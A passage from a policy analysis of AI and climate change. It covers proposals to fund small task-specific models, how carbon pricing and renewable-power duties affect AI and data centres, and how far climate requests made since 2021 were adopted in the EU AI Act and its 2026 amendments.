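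They also wanted money for test beds, where developers can try out software before anyone relies on it. In France, for example, the grid operator RTE runs a competition for algorithms that control a power network. Many publicly funded pilots fail later because start-ups have no way to sell their products in regulated industries such as electricity. Clutton-Brock and colleagues therefore proposed that governments and regulated companies invest jointly in such start-ups. They argued that research on energy-efficient AI should draw mainly on AI budgets, so that it doesn't use up money for climate projects.

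Germany was an early funder. In 2021 its environment ministry announced a five-point programme, worth about $170 million, for environmentally and socially just AI. Comparable funding calls in Austria and Sweden were worth around $8 million each.

Governments also influence the market as customers. The 2021 report recommended that they buy AI and computing only from companies with a net-zero target for scopes 1, 2 and 3, and that these companies ask the same of their own suppliers. The United Kingdom already had a similar rule for its suppliers.

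A company can keep its climate target and its government contracts while its emissions grow. Google's emissions rose by 16% in 2025, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, and the company now calls its 2030 climate goals a "moonshot", according to Fortune (2026). Gupta and colleagues propose a better test for awarding contracts, under which agencies would favour vendors that demonstrate energy efficiency, buy renewable power and report their emissions openly.

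### The case for small models

The German panel's first recommendation is to fund small AI models built for one task. German manufacturers mostly use AI to predict machine failures, check quality and control processes, which seldom require a large language model. Small models use less energy and can run on modest hardware. Gupta and colleagues argue that they also suit the small and medium-sized firms that make up most of Germany's AI industry, so funding these models would serve both climate and industrial policy.

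The panel also wants funding for alternatives to today's generative models, and welcomed a challenge run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, on new computing concepts. It supports this position with a 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current language models was unlikely to produce much more powerful ones.

That argument looks weak in late 2026. The strongest general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Their developers changed training methods as well as scale, so this progress does not strictly refute the surveyed researchers. But a government that funded research only into other approaches would exclude the one that has achieved the most.

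The case for small models in factories doesn't depend on that bet. Suppose a manufacturer checked a machine's vibrations once a second by sending each reading to a large model. At 0.24 watt-hours per check, the figure Google gives for a median text prompt, the checks would use about 7,600 kWh a year per machine. A small classifier could do the job on an ordinary computer, and broader abilities, such as proving theorems, would not help it recognise a worn bearing.

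Large models may even help small ones spread. The panel lists a lack of data, uncertain costs and legal hurdles among the reasons firms adopt AI slowly. A large model that can write software could build and test a specialised one for a firm with no AI staff, and the firm would use the energy to run the large model once rather than for every sensor reading. Small language models are a riskier investment, because the energy large models need for a given task is falling fast. Public money for specialised AI therefore looks safest where the data come from sensors and machines.

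### How a carbon price reaches AI

Carbon pricing makes emitters pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, through a tax or tradable permits. Kaack and colleagues were already recommending it in 2020.

A carbon price affects computing by raising electricity bills. The training run in the earlier example would cause 387 tonnes of emissions in Poland or 24 tonnes in France. At an assumed €80 per tonne, and if power stations passed on exactly what they paid, the developer would pay about €31,000 extra in Poland or €1,900 in France. The developer could save money by moving the run, using fewer chips or training a smaller model. German data centres emitted about 6.5 million tonnes in 2024 from their energy use, which would cost €520 million at the same price.

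A carbon price affects AI applications by making fossil fuels more expensive. At €80 per tonne, burning a barrel of oil costs almost €35 more, which can outweigh a modest saving from AI at the well. In the office building with AI-controlled heating, the carbon price instead increases the savings from AI. If the building burns gas that emits 0.2 tonnes per MWh, the 50 MWh that AI saves each year beyond ordinary controls are worth an extra €800 to the owner. The owner receives this through a smaller bill, so nobody has to prove to an official what would have happened without AI. A high fuel price also discourages the tenants from turning up the heating.

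A carbon price can fail to offset AI's effect on fossil fuels. In the Alpine model, AI added about 0.7 billion tonnes of emissions a year with a carbon price of $80 per tonne and 0.1 billion with a price of $308. These figures compare emissions with and without AI at the same carbon price, so total emissions could still be lower than without a price. Under a binding cap, cheaper oil would raise the price of permits but leave capped emissions unchanged. The cap would have to cover the places where people burn the extra fuel, and many countries have no cap.

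Faster economic growth is another reason for strict climate policy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a model of the economy and the climate to project annual emissions under weak climate policy of 61.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, or 76.2 billion if AI affects the economy as earlier digital technology did. Projections that far ahead depend heavily on assumptions about growth.

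### Exemptions and renewable power for data centres

The EU caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade emission permits. Member states may compensate some energy-intensive industries for the resulting rise in electricity prices, so that factories don't move to countries without a carbon price. Gupta and colleagues oppose extending this compensation to data centres, except for those that meet very strict standards on efficiency, renewable energy and waste heat.

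Compensation weakens the incentive to save energy. If a state refunded three quarters of the carbon cost in the training example, the developer would save about €7,300 by moving the run from Poland to France, instead of €29,000. The panel fears that operators would then build inefficient data centres that run for decades. It also considers the risk of relocation small, because operators can pass on costs and often have to keep data in a particular country. It bases this judgement on what it calls a first assessment.

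Fairness is another concern because all electricity customers share the cost of the grid connections that data centres need. In Ireland, which has one of the world's highest densities of data centres, household electricity prices rose by 25.9% between 2024 and 2025, though this doesn't show that data centres caused the rise. The panel found no clear evidence that data centres had raised prices in Germany.

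Operators can also avoid the grid by generating their own power. Day and Chediak (2026) report in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that US developers are turning to purpose-built gas plants. The panel opposes exempting on-site generation from carbon pricing.

Alongside the carbon price, AI companies and data-centre operators would have to develop enough new renewable capacity to cover the extra demand they create. If a data centre buys 100 GWh a year from an existing wind farm, the farm's former customers may simply turn to gas. A new wind farm adds to the annual supply, though the data centre will still draw on other sources when the wind drops. The panel leaves regulators to define which consumption counts as extra.

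Under the EU emissions cap, this duty may cut emissions less than it appears to. When a new wind farm replaces gas, power stations need fewer permits, and other companies can buy and use the spare ones unless the EU lowers the cap. The panel's stronger argument is that the duty would keep renewable power available for industry, transport and housing.

### Would pricing make reporting obsolete?

Gupta and colleagues write that economic instruments such as carbon pricing "render many reporting and accounting obligations obsolete", yet three of their twelve main recommendations call for mandatory disclosure. Their detailed proposals extend disclosure to water use, hardware replacement and electronic waste.

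The two positions are only partly compatible. A company that pays for every tonne it emits has a reason to cut emissions even if it publishes nothing, so a government could drop reports whose only purpose is to create that pressure. But a grid operator cannot learn from a carbon price how much power a new data centre will draw, and a buyer cannot learn from it which model uses less energy. A carbon price also doesn't cover water use or electronic waste, and it has no effect on computing in countries that don't have one. The panel does not name the duties it would drop. European power stations already pay for their emissions, so by the panel's own reasoning some of the reports it asks for should already be unnecessary.

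## Climate in AI law: what was proposed and what was adopted

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its stricter duties on high-risk systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. In August 2021, Kaack and four colleagues (Priya Donti, Jesse Dunietz, Konstantin Klemmer and Nikola Milojevic-Dupont), on behalf of Climate Change AI, commented on the draft.

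*CCAI’s comments on the EU’s proposed Harmonized Rules on AI* summarises Climate Change AI's two main requests: that climate effects count in deciding which systems are high-risk, and that suppliers of high-risk systems report how their products affect emissions.

### What the two requests would have changed

Under the draft, the Commission could add a use to the high-risk list only if it endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Kaack and her co-authors wanted a substantial increase in emissions to count as well. A supplier of oil-exploration software might then have had to manage the product's risks, check its training data and design it for human supervision before selling it in the EU. Most of these duties would not lower emissions, since supervising the software, for example, does not reduce the amount of oil it finds. The classification would have mattered mainly by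 bringing such software under the reporting duty in the second request.

The draft already required suppliers of high-risk systems to document the computing resources used for them. Kaack and her co-authors wanted suppliers to report the emissions from that computing and the projected increases or reductions in emissions from the systems' applications. A company selling software to balance a power grid would have reported the emissions from its computers and estimated how much gas-fired generation the software might replace. Governments could have used the data to plan emissions cuts.

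Without the first request, the second would have missed some of the applications that matter most for the climate. Under the second request alone, only suppliers of software on the high-risk list would have had to describe its effects on emissions. That list includes some safety software for power grids and software for sorting job applications, but not software for oil exploration.

### Parliament's amendments and the final law

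In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act with many more environmental duties. It would have allowed the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list because they endangered the environment. Suppliers would have had to design high-risk systems to log their energy use, and developers of large general models would have had to reduce the energy their models use. Many deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, would have had to assess foreseeable environmental harm before using a high-risk system.

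A statement carried by idw, a German science news service, welcomed Parliament's recognition of environmental risks. As an example of an indirect effect, it cited AI that leads farmers to use too much nitrogen fertiliser.

Parliament's classification rule resembles the one Kaack and her co-authors requested, but other groups wanted it too. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch proposed environmental impact as a criterion. It also asked for transparency about energy use and emissions at every risk level. The order of events doesn't show whose arguments, if anyone's, persuaded Parliament.

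Most of Parliament's environmental duties disappeared in negotiations with the member states. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 names environmental protection among its aims but has few specific provisions:

- Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must document the computation they used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know the energy figure, they may estimate it from the computation.
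- The Commission must request technical standards for reducing the resource use of high-risk systems and for developing general-purpose models efficiently.
- The Commission's AI Office and the member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover environmental sustainability.
- By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress with the energy standards for general-purpose models and assess whether the EU needs binding measures.

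The Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes its own measurement method, says the technical standards are still to come. Providers of high-risk systems must also report incidents that seriously harm the environment, but this duty is better suited to sudden events, such as a chemical spill, than to a gradual rise in emissions.

| Request in 2021 | Parliament's version, 2023 | Final law, 2024 | Result |
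|---|---|---|---|
| Count climate effects when classifying systems as high-risk | Environmental harm counts | Only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights counts | Absent |
| Report computing emissions of high-risk systems | Systems log their energy use | Suppliers document computing resources; energy figures only for general-purpose models | Partly adopted |
| Report emissions effects of applications | Many deployers assess environmental harm | No duty | Absent |

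The final law adopted little of what was proposed. The duty on high-risk systems hardly changed from the Commission's draft, and the new energy figures apply to a different group of products.

Some legal scholars would dispute the first "absent". The Act's opening article mentions environmental protection together with fundamental rights, so they conclude that a threat to the environment counts wherever the Act refers to those rights. Under this reading, the Commission could add environmentally harmful uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas the list already covers, which do not include oil exploration.

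### Inference, applications and secrecy

Critics read the energy rule for general-purpose models as covering only development, because it appears in a part of the Act about how providers develop a model. Under that reading, the rule leaves out most of the energy a widely used model consumes. Measurements on BLOOM, a family of open language models, suggest that inference has used as much energy as training after 200 to 500 million uses. ChatGPT, with roughly 2.5 billion requests a day, would pass that number within five hours, though if a model took more energy to train, inference would take longer to match it.

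A code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and most large AI developers have signed it. Signatories document how much computation their models use for inference. But Ebert and colleagues point out that a provider can leave the code at any time and show compliance another way, especially if it thinks the code requires more than the law does. Gupta and colleagues add that the code has no specific method for measuring training energy or inference computation, so the results may not be comparable.

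Other models fall outside the energy rule. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document computing resources but not energy use, and providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Small specialised models are usually neither high-risk nor general-purpose. They use little energy, so leaving them out matters less for the footprint of computing, but they include many of the tools that change emissions in factories and oil fields.

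In *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024), Alder, Ebert and colleagues criticised the Act for leaving out emissions from applications such as oil and gas exploration. They also objected that only authorities can see the energy figures. Authorities must keep these figures confidential and, under the code, receive them only on request. A company choosing between two models therefore cannot compare their energy use, even if both providers have documented it fully.

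Ebert and colleagues reject the objection that publishing inference energy would reveal trade secrets. They argue that a competitor could not use the figure to work out any one undisclosed factor, because too many affect it, including the number of parameters, the way the software groups requests and the cooling system. This argument is more convincing for a single average figure than for the detailed usage data they also want.

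### Remedies proposed in 2026

Gupta and colleagues propose adding a duty to Article 26 of the Act, which governs deployers of high-risk systems. At a minimum, deployers would have to describe in words how the system affects greenhouse gas emissions and water. Kaack also co-wrote a 2025 policy brief for the computing society ACM that had called for the Act to include application-related impacts.

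The 2021 comment had put this duty on suppliers. Suppliers may not know what customers do with their products, so deployers are often better placed to describe the effects. The description would also take little work, because it needs no baseline calculation.

But the proposal would miss oil exploration, the application that critics mention most often. The German panel's recommendations do not repeat the 2021 request to consider climate effects when classifying systems as high-risk. An oil company's internal exploration software would be outside the Article 26 duty because it isn't high-risk, and outside the panel's proposed database because it isn't public-facing. A bank would have to describe the climate effects of its credit-scoring software, even though those effects may be close to zero.

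The panel also proposes two rights for users, similar to those proposed by Ebert and colleagues. One is a right to switch off generative features in search engines, browsers and coding tools. The setting would have to be easy to find and persist between sessions. A comparable EU rule already lets users of very large platforms choose recommendations not based on their personal profile, but platforms have often made the option awkward to use and quick to reset.

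The available figures suggest that switching off AI summaries in search would save little energy. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 trillion Google searches a year. If every search triggered an AI answer at Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours, the answers would use 1.2 TWh a year, or about 0.25% of what data centres consumed in 2025. The right to switch off these summaries is easier to justify as consumer protection, since many people never asked for them.

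The other right is to choose an energy-efficient model. Platforms would let users default to the most efficient model that can handle the required type of content, such as text or images. They would normally leave reasoning off until the user turned it on, and show that it uses more energy.

This could save much more. AI Energy Score measured an average ratio of 30 to 1, so a user who tries a question without reasoning and then repeats it with reasoning uses 31 units of energy instead of 30. The default would therefore save energy unless about 97% of questions needed a second attempt. This calculation ignores the user's time and any wrong answers that nobody notices. It also compares the default with a service that always reasons, whereas many services now decide automatically when to reason. If such a service used reasoning for 10% of questions, and users with a manual switch turned it on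 for 20%, the switch would raise energy use by about 74%.

Gupta and colleagues allow for this and would drop the default if studies showed that automatic selection was clearly more efficient. A default without reasoning also works poorly for agents, because an agent that fails halfway through a long task has wasted the energy it used. The proposed right covers the type of content but not the quality of the answer, so a platform could comply while using a model too weak for the job.

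### The law in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider that fails to document energy consumption now risks a penalty, but the code of practice complicates enforcement.

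The code sometimes excuses providers from supplying energy data. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act. His argument is strong because the Act already covers missing data by having the provider estimate energy from computation. A developer that rents its hardware should know roughly how much computation it paid for, even if it doesn't know exactly how much power the chips draw.

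The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho then questioned the Commission about this position and the energy rules (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). When she closed it in October, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026), though an ombudsman's conclusions do not bind the Commission.

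The Commission has also ordered a study on measuring AI's energy use, including inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it may support a common measurement framework and an energy and emissions label for AI. Both would help with the comparisons that Gupta and colleagues want, but neither is law yet, and the study deals with computing.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, clarifications of scope and simpler procedures, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new start dates for the duties for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*,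 these dates are 16 and 12 months later than planned, and rules already in force stayed in place. Providers of general-purpose models must therefore still document energy use. An environmental duty in Article 26 would have no practical effect before December 2027 unless legislators gave it an earlier date.

The German panel presented its recommendations to Environment Minister Carsten Schneider in April 2026. The Hertie School reported the presentation and the press coverage but no commitment from the ministry to adopt any of the recommendations. Schneider's ministry could fund research or argue for changes in Brussels, but it cannot amend the AI Act. An amendment requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

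### Uptake elsewhere

According to the Hertie School, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, cited the 2022 framework paper's findings. This is the clearest international use of the paper. The citation shows that the panel considered the research relevant, but not that it supported reporting duties or changes to AI law.

Some international bodies have also made recommendations. In a report on AI in Germany, the OECD suggests that government agencies work together on AI and the environment, and discusses how to measure and reduce the footprint of AI computing. This overlaps with the work of Kaack and her co-authors but isn't evidence of their influence, because many researchers have called for better measurement. The 2021 report for the Global Partnership on AI isn't independent uptake either, because Kaack was one of its lead authors. The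 Antalya pledge from the UN climate talks is voluntary.

Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU has binding rules on the energy use of individual AI models. None of the eleven requires companies to publish how much energy their AI models use for inference.

A US Senate bill from February 2024 would have ordered a federal study of AI's environmental effects and created a voluntary reporting system, but Congress did not pass it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not energy figures. China sets efficiency standards for data centres but does not require public reports. Japan requires large energy users to report their consumption and wants data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4 by 2030.

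These rules treat AI as a load on data centres, if they mention it at all. Kaack and her co-authors' more distinctive proposal was mandatory reporting on how AI applications affect emissions. It had no counterpart in regulation when Gupta and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

### Should energy law do this instead?

There is a reasonable case for keeping climate out of the AI Act. Its main procedures, such as checks before sale and human oversight, protect people from faulty or discriminatory systems, while emissions build up over years of normal use, often from software that works as intended. Oeko-Institut's *“Ecological Alignment” of the EU AI Regulation*, written for a project funded by the German Environment Agency, supports better environmental rules but finds that the Act's enforcement procedures are poorly suited to environmental risks, even with Parliament's amendments.

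A tonne of CO2 also does the same damage whether or not an algorithm was involved. If an oil company has to describe the climate effects of its AI but not those of a new drill that raises output by the same amount, the law treats equal emissions differently. Emissions caps and carbon prices avoid this problem. Extra duties could delay useful software. Gupta and colleagues themselves list legal hurdles among the reasons companies are slow to adopt AI for climate purposes.

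The main reply, from Ebert and colleagues, is that energy law usually applies to whole facilities. Two data centres can report the same electricity use even if one runs efficient searches and the other runs reasoning models that need far more energy per question. Only rules for individual models reveal the difference. EU reporting rules for data centres also stop at the EU's borders, whereas the AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained them.

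Energy law also has secrecy problems. In September 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports complained that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*. It brought the complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Hale (2026) reported in *The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water* that the EU was already planning wider disclosure by data centres.

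The reply works well for computing, where the AI Act can supply figures that energy law cannot, but it is weaker for applications. A description under Article 26 might help officials find the uses that deserve attention, but it would not limit their emissions, and it would leave out the oil industry unless the EU also changed the high-risk list. For oil exploration, limits on emissions from producing and burning the fuel would do more than an AI label.
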